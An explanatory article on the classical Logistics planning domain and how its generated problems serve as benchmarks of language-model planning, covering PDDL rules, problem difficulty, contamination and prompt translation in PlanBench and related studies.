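# Synthetic logistics planning tasks as a test of language-model reasoning

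## Planning problems and the rules of the Logistics world

The Logistics domain is a small artificial world of packages, trucks, airplanes, locations and cities. Trucks carry packages between locations in the same city, and airplanes carry them between cities. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of steps that brings certain packages to certain places. The domain has been a standard test since the 1990s in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can find such sequences. Since 2022, researchers have also given planning problems of this kind to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text and produce an answer one piece of text at a time.

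A language model that writes a correct delivery plan may have worked it out from the rules or reproduced a pattern from its training text. Telling which it did is hard and depends on the details of the rules.

### States, actions and goals

Logistics is a classical planning problem, which means that only one agent acts, the agent can see the whole state of the world, and a given action in a given situation always has the same result. Nothing breaks down or moves on its own. Because of these simplifications, a page or so of text can define the whole problem exactly, and anyone can check whether a proposed solution works by following it step by step.

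*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, defines a classical planning problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. The domain supplies the actions and the predicates, which are facts with blanks in them ("_ is at _"). A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, for example that truck t1 is at location l1-0 and package p2 is at location l1-1. Anything not in the set is false.

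Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects. The effects consist of an add list (facts that become true) and a delete list (facts that become false). In a state s, the agent can take action a only when s contains every precondition of a, or pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: cross out the facts on the delete list, write in the facts on the add list, and leave everything else alone.

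A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state contains every fact in G. The goal usually describes only part of the final state. A delivery goal, for example, gives locations for some packages, and the trucks can end up anywhere. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost, which in Logistics means the fewest actions. Many tests do not require optimal plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, accept any valid plan, however long, a standard that planning researchers call satisficing.

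To hand such a problem to a planner, a conventional search program that finds plans, researchers write it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file contains the predicates and actions, which stay the same from one problem to the next. The problem file contains one instance: its objects, its starting state and its goal. Nebel, Helmert and Mattmüller (2007), in *Projekt P3*, a programming assignment for students at the University of Freiburg, reprint the Logistics domain file from the 1998 planning competition. With shorter variable names, its action for loading a truck looks like this:

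```
(:action load-truck
  :parameters (?p ?t ?l)
  :precondition (and (OBJ ?p) (TRUCK ?t) (LOCATION ?l)
                     (at ?t ?l) (at ?p ?l))
  :effect (and (not (at ?p ?l)) (in ?p ?t)))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks, and filling them with objects from the problem file gives a concrete action, such as loading p2 into t1 at l1-1. Three of the five preconditions only check that each object is of the right kind. The other two require the truck and the package to be at the same location. After the action, the package is in the truck and no longer at that location.

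### The six actions

The 1998 file has nine predicates. Six give an object's kind: OBJ (a package), TRUCK, AIRPLANE, LOCATION, AIRPORT and CITY. An airport also counts as a location. The other three are `at`, which places a package or vehicle at a location, `in`, which places a package inside a vehicle, and `in-city`, which assigns a location to a city. No action changes an object's kind or the city a location belongs to, so actions change only `at` and `in`.

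There are six actions. The table leaves out the checks on kind.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load-truck (package, truck, location) | truck at location; package at location | package in truck | package at location |
| unload-truck (package, truck, location) | truck at location; package in truck | package at location | package in truck |
| load-airplane (package, airplane, location) | airplane at location; package at location | package in airplane | package at location |
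| unload-airplane (package, airplane, location) | airplane at location; package in airplane | package at location | package in airplane |
| drive-truck (truck, from, to, city) | truck at "from"; "from" and "to" both in the city | truck at "to" | truck at "from" |
| fly-airplane (airplane, from, to) | airplane at "from"; "from" and "to" both airports | airplane at "to" | airplane at "from" |

A package in a truck is not at any location, so the goal is not met while the package is still aboard, even if the truck is parked at the right address. A package must also be unloaded from a truck before it can be loaded into an airplane, because load-airplane requires the package to be at the airplane's location.

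Driving has no effect on the packages. They stay `in` the truck, and their position matters again only at unloading. This keeps Logistics within STRIPS, the simplest part of PDDL, where actions only add and delete facts. Planning researcher Joerg Hoffmann's collection of test domains includes both Logistics and Briefcaseworld, which needs a more complicated kind of effect because every move of the briefcase must change the position of each object inside it.

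Drive-truck requires both locations to be in the same city, so a truck can never leave its city. Similarly, an airplane that starts at an airport can only fly to airports, although the action for loading an airplane accepts any location. Drive-truck does not require the two locations to differ, so a plan may contain a drive from l1-0 to l1-0, which by the formula above changes nothing and wastes a step.

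Chalmers' *logistics domain*, a copy of the 2000 competition's file, uses the predicate `package` where the 1998 file uses `OBJ`. The rules are otherwise nearly the same.

### Rules and customs

In the usual description of Logistics, each city has one truck and one airport. One step is enough to drive between any two locations in a city or fly between any two airports, and vehicles can hold any number of packages.

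The actions already guarantee direct connections and unlimited vehicle capacity. Drive-truck requires only that both locations be in the same city, so there is no road map and no distance. No loading action has a precondition about the vehicle's current load, so a truck can carry any number of packages.

The number of trucks and airports per city, by contrast, is a convention among people who write problem files. Hoffmann includes one truck and one airport per city in describing the domain, and so does PlanBench's prompt for Logistics, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. But Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann note in *PDDL Generators*, a manual for programs that produce test problems, that problems in the 1998 competition sometimes had more than one truck in a city. The six actions work just as well in those problems.

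Published descriptions disagree about whether vehicles have limited capacity. The University of British Columbia's *SAT-encoded Logistics Planning Problems*, a page from a library of test formulas, says that trucks and airplanes do. Nebel and colleagues state that capacity is unlimited, which is correct for the PDDL version because the file has no predicate that could record how full a vehicle is. Two other domains from the 1998 competition, Mystery and Mprime, do limit both capacity and fuel, and Hoffmann describes them as logistics variants. The difference matters when writing a prompt in English, because a reader who believes that a truck holds one package will plan extra trips, making the plan valid but too long.

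A world called "Logistics" may also depart from the standard rules. Corrêa and colleagues explain PDDL with a simple logistics world in which a truck that starts in Stockholm can end up `in` London. In the competition file, a truck is `at` a location, never `in` one, and cannot leave its city.

Under the standard rules, with a truck in every city and at least one airplane, every problem can be solved by delivering the packages one at a time. The local truck drives to the package, loads it, drives to the airport and unloads it. An airplane then flies in, loads the package, flies to the destination city and unloads it. Finally, that city's truck drives to the airport, loads the package, drives to the final address and unloads it. Each package takes at most twelve actions, and fewer when a vehicle is already in place or the package stays within one city.

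Finding the shortest plan is harder, because packages can share journeys and the planner has to decide which packages should travel together. Nebel and colleagues note that optimal planning in Logistics is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every instance in time polynomial in its size. They therefore accepted student programs that produced longer plans than necessary, but gave more points for shorter plans.

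### A published problem, step by step

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a study from Google DeepMind, print one of the prompts they gave to language models. It consists of a solved Logistics problem followed by an unsolved one called logistics-c2-s2-p3-a2. The name gives the size: two cities, two locations in each, three packages, two airplanes. (The paper's summary of the domain mentions vehicle capacities, but the problem files contain no such thing.)

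City c0 contains locations l0-0 and l0-1, and city c1 contains l1-0 and l1-1. The airports are l0-0 and l1-0. At the start the objects stand as follows:

- truck t0 is at l0-1 and truck t1 is at l1-0
- airplanes a0 and a1 are both at l0-0
- package p0 is at l0-1, p1 is at l1-0 and p2 is at l1-1

The goal is p0 at l0-1, p1 at l1-0 and p2 at l0-0. Packages p0 and p1 are already in place, so only p2 has to move, from the ordinary location in c1 to the airport of c0. The plan must leave the other two where they are or return them there.

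The prompt ends here because the model has to supply the plan. Eight actions are enough. Each row of the table shows where t1, a0 and p2 are after the action. The other objects never move, with t0 and p0 at l0-1, a1 at l0-0 and p1 at l1-0.

| Step | Action | t1 | a0 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | at l1-0 | at l0-0 | at l1-1 |
| 1 | drive-truck t1 l1-0 l1-1 c1 | at l1-1 | at l0-0 | at l1-1 |
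| 2 | load-truck p2 t1 l1-1 | at l1-1 | at l0-0 | in t1 |
| 3 | drive-truck t1 l1-1 l1-0 c1 | at l1-0 | at l0-0 | in t1 |
| 4 | unload-truck p2 t1 l1-0 | at l1-0 | at l0-0 | at l1-0 |
| 5 | fly-airplane a0 l0-0 l1-0 | at l1-0 | at l1-0 | at l1-0 |
| 6 | load-airplane p2 a0 l1-0 | at l1-0 | at l1-0 | in a0 |
| 7 | fly-airplane a0 l1-0 l0-0 | at l1-0 | at l0-0 | in a0 |
| 8 | unload-airplane p2 a0 l0-0 | at l1-0 | at l0-0 | at l0-0 |

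Each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that action. For example, load-airplane in step 6 requires both a0 and p2 to be at l1-0, where steps 5 and 4 put them, respectively. After step 8, all three goal facts are true.

Small changes can make the plan fail. Without step 4, p2 is still in the truck at step 6, so it cannot be loaded. Without step 8, every action is legal and the airplane ends at the right airport, but the plan misses the goal because p2 is in a0 rather than at l0-0. A plan that sends t0 to fetch p2 fails at its first drive because no city contains both l0-1 and l1-1.

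Every plan needs at least eight actions. Airplanes cannot reach l1-1, and t0 cannot leave c0, so t1 must drive to p2, load it, drive to the airport and unload it. Both airplanes start in the other city, so one of them must fly in, load p2, fly back and unload it. Ten different plans have this length, because either airplane can be used and its flight in can come before any of the four truck actions or after the last one. A reference plan stored with a problem is therefore only one of several correct answers, even when it is optimal.

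Even this tiny world has 8,192 states. Each of the four vehicles has two possible positions, for 16 combinations, and each of the three packages has eight (four locations, two trucks and two airplanes), for 512. The solved problem before it in the prompt also has three packages, but its four cities and four airplanes give it 16,777,216 states.

That solved problem shows that a valid plan may not be optimal. Packages p0 and p1 must go to l2-0, the airport of city c2, and p2 must go to l1-1. The plan in the prompt has 21 actions, including five flights, but three flights are enough. Airplane a1 can fly empty from l1-0 to l0-0 to pick up p1 and p2, return to l1-0 to drop p2 and take on p0, and then fly to l2-0 with p0 and p1. The truck and loading actions stay the same, so the total falls to 19. Bohnet and colleagues took their solutions from the planner Fast Downward, and evidently did not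 run it here in a mode that guarantees the shortest plan. A model that imitated this example closely would learn to write valid plans with unnecessary flights.

### From planner benchmark to language-model test

The Logistics domain is older than PDDL. Kautz and Selman (1996) credit it to work that Manuela Veloso published in 1992, and Hoffmann also names Veloso as the author of the first version.

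Kautz and Selman wanted hard problems for a new method. Their idea was to turn a planning problem into a formula of propositional logic and give the formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a general-purpose program that looks for true-or-false values that make a whole formula true. Each variable stands for one fact at one time step. For Logistics they found an encoding so compact that it has no variables for actions at all. This rule covers all loading:

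at(obj, loc, i) → at(obj, loc, i+1) ∨ ∃x [ in(obj, x, i+1) ∧ at(x, loc, i) ∧ at(x, loc, i+1) ]

Here x stands for any truck or airplane. A package that is at a location at time i is, at time i+1, either still there or inside a vehicle that was there at both times. A similar rule covers unloading. Once the solver has found a consistent series of states, the actions follow from the differences between consecutive states.

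The method worked well. Graphplan, one of the best planners of the day, had found no plan after ten hours on the problem logistics.c, with 65 actions in 13 time steps (actions that do not interfere with one another can share a step). Walksat, a SAT solver that uses randomized local search, solved it in 1.9 seconds with the compact encoding. By 1998 their later program Blackbox could find a 105-action plan in six minutes in a Logistics world with 10^16 possible states.

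Kautz and Selman also explain how a logical formula can capture planning, even though planning is generally harder than satisfiability. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS-style actions, but that result depends on problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. If plans are limited to polynomial length, the problem becomes NP-complete, like satisfiability. Logistics belongs to this easier case because twelve actions per package always suffice.

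Four of these problems, logistics.a to logistics.d, became standard test formulas for SAT solvers. On the University of British Columbia's list, they have five to nine packages, and the largest formula has 4,713 variables and 21,991 clauses.

The planning competitions then brought the domain into common use. Hoffmann credits Selman and Kautz with the version for the first competition, which took place in June 1998 alongside a conference on AI planning systems. McDermott (2000) reports in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that five planners took part. According to the web page *AIPS Competitions*, there were 155 problems from six domains. One was Logistics, and two were "mystery" domains, which disguised logistics problems by giving the objects and actions meaningless names. Drew McDermott devised this disguise long before anyone thought of using it to test a language model.

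The 2000 planning competition used Logistics again. Bacchus (2001) reports in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* that the planners in 2000 were orders of magnitude faster than those of two years earlier.

Before language models, the Logistics domain tested how fast planners were and how large a problem they could solve. With a language model, researchers also have to ask whether it is really using the rules, a question that didn't arise for planners because they do nothing except apply the rules they get as input. The Arizona State group first released PlanBench in 2022. Its enlarged edition starts with two domains from the planning competitions: Logistics, and Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. That edition has about 26,250 prompts, which cover plan writing and several other kinds of question.

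### Why testers wanted an artificial world

Most early claims that language models could plan rested on everyday tasks. Asked to plan a child's birthday party, for example, a model might give sensible steps, such as choosing a date, sending invitations and ordering a cake. The web is full of such lists. The model may have worked out which steps make others possible, or it may have drawn on similar lists in its training data, and a good answer doesn't show which. Valmeekam and colleagues start from this objection in motivating their benchmark, arguing that common-sense tasks make it hard to distinguish planning from retrieval of vast world knowledge.

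Such answers are also hard to mark. There is no agreed list of what a party plan must contain, and two judges may well disagree. Earlier studies of what GPT-3 could do often consisted of a handful of examples and a verdict on each. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to remove this subjectivity, so their system automatically generates the questions and checks the answers.

Logistics suits tests of reasoning because each problem is self-contained. Each PlanBench prompt begins by describing the actions, their preconditions and their effects, so a model needs no outside knowledge about freight. PlanBench adds that everyday requests often come with unusual restrictions, and that a useful system must act on those restrictions rather than on what is normally true. A formal domain lets a tester add such a restriction and check whether the model follows it.

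A program can generate a practically unlimited supply of problems by placing trucks and packages at random in a world of any chosen size, and a planner can then solve them. Bohnet and colleagues built thousands of training examples this way. Corrêa and colleagues produced 360 new problems in eight other domains so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They list scalability and automatic checking among their main reasons for testing models on planning. Checking takes no human judgement because a program called a validator carries out each proposed plan and reports whether it is valid. It accepts any correct plan, even one that nobody anticipated.

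Planning problems on everyday subjects can still be marked automatically. Bohnet and colleagues also use trip-planning problems in ordinary English, with enough constraints on dates and flights that only one itinerary fits, so the grader can compare the answer with the stored one. This method requires every problem to have a unique solution, while Logistics problems can have several.

A fresh random instance makes it very unlikely that a model has memorized the answer to that particular problem, but it does much less to rule out memory of the method. The recipe of truck, airplane, truck solves every standard instance, and a model may have learned it from public material about the domain or simply from knowing how parcels travel. The domain file has been public since 1998, students have had it as homework, and the English description in PlanBench's Logistics prompt matches the one on Hoffmann's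 web page almost word for word. The names also help, since a model hardly needs a rule to know that airplanes fly between airports. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore supply versions of both domains that replace the names with misleading words or random strings.

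## Generating problems and setting their difficulty

Researchers usually create Logistics problems with a generator, a program that takes a few numbers, such as how many cities and packages to include, and writes a complete PDDL problem file. The user chooses the size of the world, but the generator sets all starting positions and package destinations at random. Two problems of the same size can therefore need very different amounts of work, which makes it harder to compare test scores by problem size.

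### From settings to a problem file

One public Logistics generator comes from Hoffmann's collection, which covered 20 domains. Seipp and colleagues kept it in a much larger collection released in March 2022. The generator has four main settings: the number of cities (c), locations per city (s), packages (p) and airplanes (a). The newer manual by Seipp and colleagues also lists an optional number of trucks, which must be at least one per city, and a random seed, which fixes the random choices so that others can recreate the same problem.

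Suppose the settings are two cities, two locations in each, one package and one airplane. The program first names the objects and writes down the facts that never change, such as which location belongs to which city. Then it makes its random choices. According to the documentation, it puts each truck at a random location in its own city and each airplane at a random airport, and draws the packages' starting points and destinations from all the locations. The result might look like this:

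```
(define (problem logistics-c2-s2-p1-a1)
  (:domain logistics-strips)
  (:objects a0 c0 c1 t0 t1 l0-0 l0-1 l1-0 l1-1 p0)
  (:init
    (AIRPLANE a0) (CITY c0) (CITY c1) (TRUCK t0) (TRUCK t1)
    (LOCATION l0-0) (in-city l0-0 c0)
    (LOCATION l0-1) (in-city l0-1 c0)
    (LOCATION l1-0) (in-city l1-0 c1)
    (LOCATION l1-1) (in-city l1-1 c1)
    (AIRPORT l0-0) (AIRPORT l1-0) (OBJ p0)
    (at t0 l0-1) (at t1 l1-0) (at a0 l1-0) (at p0 l0-1))
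  (:goal (and (at p0 l1-1))))
```

Problems of this size differ only in the last line of the starting state and in the goal. These contain five random choices: one of two positions for each truck, one of two for the airplane, one of four starting locations for the package and one of four destinations.

A planner then solves the problem. Here the shortest plan has ten actions: three to bring the package to the airport of c0, four to fly it to c1, and three to deliver it there. Bohnet and colleagues likewise create a starting state and a goal for their own data, write them as a PDDL problem, and solve it with Fast Downward. The plan can serve as a reference, and its length gives the researchers a measure of difficulty that they didn't have when they chose the settings.

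The last step is to remove duplicates, which are common in small worlds. The settings above allow only 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 different problems, so a thousand runs of the generator must produce mostly repeats. Bohnet and colleagues report generating 40,000 Blocksworld samples with three to seven blocks, of which only about 28,000 were unique. Their Blocksworld program also skips any problem whose start and goal are identical, but they describe no such check for Logistics.

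In general, with one truck per city, the number of different problems is

s^c × c^a × (cs)^(2p)

With two cities, two locations in each and two airplanes, there are 256 distinct problems with one package, 4,096 with two and 65,536 with three. Removing duplicates can therefore change the share of problems in a data set that have each number of packages. If a generator chooses between one and two packages with equal probability and runs until it has found all of these one- and two-package problems, about 94% of the unique problems will have two packages.

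Valmeekam and colleagues generated 285 Logistics problems for PlanBench, compared with 600 in their main Blocksworld set. They report how the Logistics problems vary in number of objects and optimal plan length. Bohnet and colleagues divide their Logistics problems into those with one or two packages and those with three to five, with 13,483 training problems and 500 test problems in each group.

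A label such as "one or two packages" gives little information about the rest of the planning world, including its number of cities and airplanes. If the 13,983 problems under that label are all different, some must come from worlds of other sizes, because the small world with two cities and two airplanes has only 4,352 problems of that kind.

Hoffmann tried to imitate published problems with his generators, but he didn't claim that the ranges of problems were valid or that the problems were of an adequate kind. In general, he used "the most obvious first-guess randomization strategy." This is a sensible way to produce test files for planners, but it's less obviously a good way to produce an exam where problem size is meant to indicate difficulty.

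### What the settings do to the number of states

The settings determine how many states the world has. With one truck per city, the number is

s^c × c^a × (cs + c + a)^p

The three factors count the possible positions of the trucks, the airplanes and the packages. A package can be at a location, in a truck or in an airplane. The two-city problem in the previous section therefore has 2² × 2² × 8³ = 8,192 states, and the four-city example has 2⁴ × 4⁴ × 16³ = 16,777,216.

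The table starts from the two-city problem and increases one setting at a time. The last column gives the average number of loading and unloading actions in a shortest plan, assuming every start and destination is equally likely.

| World | Objects | States | Average loading and unloading actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2-s2-p3-a2 | 13 | 8,192 | 7.5 |
| one more airplane | 14 | 23,328 | 7.5 |
| one more location in each city | 15 | 36,000 | 9 |
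| one more package | 14 | 65,536 | 10 |
| one more city, with its truck | 17 | 95,832 | 9 |

An extra city adds the most objects and states, but an extra package adds more handling. An extra airplane nearly triples the number of states without adding any handling.

An extra airplane can never make the shortest plan longer, since it can stay where it is. It can make the plan shorter if it starts at an airport where a package is waiting. *Optimal Solutions to Large Logistics Planning Domain Problems* (Paul, Röger and colleagues, 2017) proves that if deliveries connect a group of cities, directly or through other cities, some optimal plan uses only one airplane for the whole group. The same is true of trucks and the locations within a city. A planner still has to work out which vehicle to use, but if two airplanes start at the same airport, it can ignore one of them.

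Two consecutive problems in PlanBench's published Logistics data differ only in that the second has an extra airplane, parked next to the original one. Both have two cities with two locations each, and the same four packages with the same starts and destinations. The extra airplane raises the number of states from 19,208 to 65,536, but the shortest plan has 22 actions in both problems.

The number of states matters mainly for a program that searches blindly. A good planner examines only a tiny fraction of the states, and a person working with pencil and paper examines even fewer. If a model's accuracy falls as the number of states rises, the cause may well be something else that also increases, such as the length of the problem description or the plan.

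### How much work each package needs

A package's start and destination determine how many load and unload actions it needs. The table gives this number for each kind of journey, and the share of packages that make that journey in a world with two cities and two locations in each.

| Journey | Loading and unloading actions | Share of packages |
|---|---|---|
| none: the package is already at its destination | 0 | 4 in 16 |
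| to another location in the same city | 2 | 4 in 16 |
| from one airport to another | 2 | 2 in 16 |
| between an airport and an ordinary location in another city | 4 | 4 in 16 |
| between ordinary locations in different cities | 6 | 2 in 16 |

These are minimum numbers, and an optimal plan never has to exceed them. Paul and colleagues show that passing a package from one truck to another can't shorten a plan. If truck 1 brings a package part of the way and truck 2 takes it on from there, the planner can delete truck 1's loading and unloading of the package and have truck 2 drive to the package's original position, load it and drive back. This removes two actions and adds two drives, so the plan does not get longer.

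Under uniform random placement, the average number of loading and unloading actions per package is

2(s − 1)/(cs) + ((c − 1)/c) × (6 − 4/s)

The first term covers journeys within a city and the second covers journeys between cities. The average is 2.5 for two cities with two locations each, 3.25 for four such cities, and 4 for five cities with three locations each. It approaches 6 as the number of cities and the number of locations per city grow, because most packages then travel between ordinary locations in different cities.

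Small worlds also contain many packages that don't need to move. The chance that a random destination matches the start is 1/(cs), which is one in four for the two-city world and one in eight for the four-city one. In the two-city world, a nominal three-package problem has three packages to move only 42% of the time, two 42% of the time, one 14% of the time, and none about 1.6% of the time.

The unsolved problem that Bohnet and colleagues print belongs to the 14%. It has three packages, but only p2 has to move, so it is in practice a one-package problem. With only one package in the same small world, a quarter of all problems would need no actions unless the generator filtered them out.

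Small worlds have the largest share of packages that start at their destination, so nominal size overstates the work most in the problems that are supposed to be easiest. A model can therefore look better on small problems than it would if every package had to move. Researchers can correct for this by counting only the packages that have to move, or by redrawing any destination that matches the package's start.

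PlanBench also has problems with the same settings but different shortest-plan lengths. The problem that follows the pair with 22 actions has the same settings as the second of that pair: two cities, two locations in each, four packages and two airplanes. It therefore has the same 14 objects and 65,536 states. But one package is already in place, two only need to move within their city, and the fourth goes from an airport to an ordinary location in the other city, so the shortest plan has 12 actions instead of 22.

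Plan length is thus a better measure of the work than the number of objects, and a researcher who has solved every problem with a planner already has it. However, it counts two kinds of action equally. Of the 22 actions in the longer plan, 16 are loading and unloading, which follow directly from the packages' starts and destinations. The other six are drives and flights, which depend on how the deliveries are combined into trips.

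### Finding a plan and finding the shortest one

A planner that delivers the packages one at a time never has to backtrack, because no delivery can block another. Each package takes at most twelve actions, so a problem with 100 packages needs at most 1,200, and a simple program can write them out almost instantly.

For the PlanBench problem with a 22-action plan, this method produces a 27-action plan if it takes the packages in order. Both plans have 16 loading and unloading actions, but the one-at-a-time plan has 11 drives and flights instead of 6, mainly because the airplane twice flies out empty to collect a single package. In the shorter plan, the airplane carries one package on the way out and two on the way back.

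Finding the shortest plan means finding all such savings, and this is the NP-hard part of Logistics. Paul and colleagues cite Malte Helmert's 2003 proof that even deciding whether a problem has a plan within a given length is NP-complete.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it doesn't establish whether a particular three-package problem is hard. A computer can search all 8,192 states of the two-city world in a moment. There is also a polynomial-time algorithm, mentioned by Paul and colleagues, whose plans are never more than a third longer than the shortest one. Unless P = NP, however, no family of polynomial-time algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the optimum on every problem.

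The difficulty comes from deliveries that interact. Paul and colleagues analyze this by drawing an arrow for each delivery, from the package's current location to its destination. Suppose a truck starts at location D in a city where three packages must go from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. These arrows form a circle, so whichever of A, B and C the truck visits first, it must return there to deliver the last package. It therefore needs four drives, one more than the number of locations it has to visit, and the shortest plan has ten actions.

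If the third package instead goes from A to C, the truck can drive to A, B and C in that order and deliver everything on the way. The plan then has nine actions, although the numbers of objects, states, and loading and unloading actions are unchanged.

With many packages, the circles overlap. One extra visit to a location can break several circles at once, so adding a drive for each circle can overestimate the number of drives needed. Paul and colleagues compute the smallest set of locations whose removal would leave no circles, which gives a lower limit on the number of locations that need more than one visit. They extend this to circles that involve both trucks and airplanes, because a truck may have to wait for a package that an airplane hasn't yet brought.

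These repeat visits add little to the length of a plan, but they can make the shortest plan much harder to find. In one problem with 100 packages from the 2000 competition, the shortest plan has 590 actions. Counting only the necessary loading and unloading and one trip to each place that needs one gives 583, just seven fewer. When Paul and colleagues guided their search with this count alone, they failed to find an optimal plan within a million evaluated states. When they also counted the circles, they found one after evaluating 1,787.

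Size was a poor predictor of this kind of difficulty in their random problems. The team generated 26 problems with six locations in each city, one truck per city and a single airplane. Their best method solved a problem with 90 packages and 30 cities after evaluating 1,541 states, but reached its limit of a million states without solving one with 45 packages and 15 cities. It evaluated 23,776 states to solve a problem with 40 packages and only 566 to solve one with 50.

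Planners that guarantee optimal plans still failed on many Logistics problems long after other planners could solve them easily. At the 2000 competition, TALplanner, an entrant in the track for hand-tailored planners, solved all of the large additional problems very quickly. Its plans were between 3.7% and 9.5% longer than necessary on the problems that Paul and colleagues selected for their 2017 comparison. The team believed they were the first to find optimal plans for every Logistics problem from the two competitions. Several leading general-purpose planners still couldn't solve most of the problems in the comparison.

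Researchers can make the problems almost as large as they like if they only need valid plans. To guarantee an optimal plan for every problem, they must keep the problems fairly small or use a special solver like the one from 2017.

If a test accepts any valid plan, a language model can pass without facing the NP-hard part of Logistics, because it can deliver the packages one at a time. Larger problems then require longer and more accurate tracking of where the truck is and which packages it has unloaded, but no new idea. The model has to account for how deliveries interact only if the test requires the shortest plan, as PlanBench's separate task on cost-optimal planning does.

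### Making problems hard on purpose

The standard Logistics generator has no setting for how strongly deliveries interact. Adding packages makes circular dependencies between deliveries more likely, but it also makes the plan longer, so changing the number of packages can't vary interaction separately from plan length.

Nomystery, another transport domain in the collection of Seipp and colleagues, shows how a generator can control a problem's tightness separately from its size. A single truck delivers packages along roads of different lengths, and driving each road uses fuel. The generator first draws a random map with random deliveries. A special solver then computes M, the minimum fuel the deliveries require, and the generator gives the truck C × M units, with C chosen by the user. At C = 1 the truck has just enough fuel for an optimal route. At C = 1.5 it has 50% more, which allows some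 detours. Lowering C toward 1 tightens the problem, and the map, the packages and the number of objects can all stay the same.

According to the manual, problems with twelve locations and twelve packages become quite challenging for leading planners when C is close to 1. But the organizers of a later competition found that tight fuel made problems easier for planners that search for the shortest plan, because the limit ruled out so many actions that it left less to search. They used three values of C, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, and gave the tightest problems more packages and locations. Since the effect of C on difficulty depends on the kind of planner, researchers can't assume that what is hard for a planner is also hard for a language model.

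Standard Logistics has no fuel limit to adjust, but a researcher can still select from random problems after generating them, for example by keeping only those in which every package changes city, or by sorting problems of the same plan length by their number of circles. Valmeekam and colleagues note that PlanBench users can build such requirements into the problem generator. They did something similar for one of their tests, which checks whether a model can extend a pattern. Its problems contain repeated situations, such as a truck dropping off a package where the next one is waiting. Longer problems then repeat the same routine more times, so the plan grows without becoming more complicated.

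Some newer generators learn to produce valid, varied and difficult problems without seeing any examples. Their inputs are the domain file, a list of conditions that a sensible starting state must meet, and a maximum size. This approach could replace much hand-tuning, although the result depends on which solver is used to measure difficulty.

### Old files, new files and near-copies

Random generation also helps with contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes the test questions or their answers. Bohnet and colleagues link to public copies of the problem files from the 1998 and 2000 competitions. PlanBench's problems and reference plans are also online. Training text drawn from much of the web may include any of these problems, so a model's correct answer could come from memory.

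A researcher can avoid testing a model on problems it saw in training by generating new ones after the training has ended. An accidental repeat is extremely unlikely in a large world. But the world with one package and one airplane has only 128 problems, so a published set of a few hundred generated problems probably includes nearly all of them.

A new file may contain an old problem with different labels. Of the 128 problems, 32 are already solved at the start. The other 96 form 48 pairs that differ only in which city is named c0 and which is named c1. With three packages and two airplanes, renumbering the cities, packages and airplanes can produce up to 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 different files for the same problem. A program that compares the files word for word will treat them all as new. If some are in the training data and others are in the test, a model can score well on the test by learning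 to swap labels.

The pair of PlanBench problems with 22 actions shows that a near-copy can turn up inside a prompt. PlanBench's one-shot prompts show the model one solved problem before the question, and in this part of the data the solved problem is always the one just before it in the list. So the prompt for the second problem of the pair includes the first problem and its full plan. The only change is an extra airplane, which the plan can ignore, so the model can answer correctly by copying the plan word for word. The neighboring problems in the list differ much more, so this is no reason to dismiss the whole set, but testing whether the example's plan also solves the question would have easily prevented this copying.

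The generator changes the positions and numbers of objects but never the six actions, so new problems don't make the domain less familiar to a model. To test a model on unfamiliar rules, researchers have to change the domain as well, and some have begun to write programs that generate entire planning domains at random.

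## Turning a formal problem into questions for a model

A planner needs PDDL files, but a language model can take any text, so researchers have to decide how to word each problem. They can give the model the PDDL itself or translate it into English, and they can add solved examples. They also decide what to ask. Most tests require a whole plan, but some require something smaller, such as what changes after a single action.

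### From PDDL to English and back

Translating a problem is mechanical. For each predicate and each action, a researcher writes one template, a sentence with blanks. A program fills the blanks with object names and joins the sentences. Valmeekam and colleagues build PlanBench's prompts this way. Each one has a description of the rules, one or more solved examples, and then the starting facts and goal of a new problem. Here are some pieces of the Logistics prompt beside the PDDL:

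| PDDL | English in the prompt |
|---|---|
| `(at p0 l1-0)` | package_0 is at location_1_0 |
| `(AIRPORT l1-0)` | location_1_0 is an airport |
| `(TRUCK t1)` | no sentence; the name truck_1 has to convey it |
| `(load-airplane p0 a1 l1-0)` | load package_0 into airplane_1 at location_1_0 |
| load-truck requires `(at ?t ?l)` and `(at ?p ?l)` | "only if the package and the truck are in the same location" |
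| unload-truck requires `(at ?t ?l)` and `(in ?p ?t)` | "only if the package is in the truck" |

A parser translates the model's answer back into a PDDL plan that a validator can check. The solved example puts each action on its own line and closes the plan with an end marker, which encourages the model to do the same. The parser matches each line to a template, or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. If the parser can't find a plan in the answer, PlanBench counts the answer as wrong.

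Bohnet and colleagues use similar templates but keep the short PDDL names, which gives English sentences like "p2 is at l1-1." For *ACPBench*, a set of planning questions from IBM Research, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) tried having a language model write the templates. The results were unreliable, so five researchers wrote the templates by hand.

A small bug in the program that translates a formal problem into English can make the question impossible to answer. One Logistics prompt in PlanBench's appendix has 21 packages, p0 to p20, but the English version evidently keeps only the first digit of each number. Eleven packages therefore appear as package_1, and the goal requires package_1 to be in eleven places at once. The 72-action reference plan uses the correct names, which the model is not given.

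The last row of the table shows a subtler problem. In PDDL, a package can be unloaded from a truck at a location only if the truck is there. The English rule drops this condition and adds that the package ends up wherever the truck is. But the unloading action also includes a location, and no English rule requires it to match the truck's.

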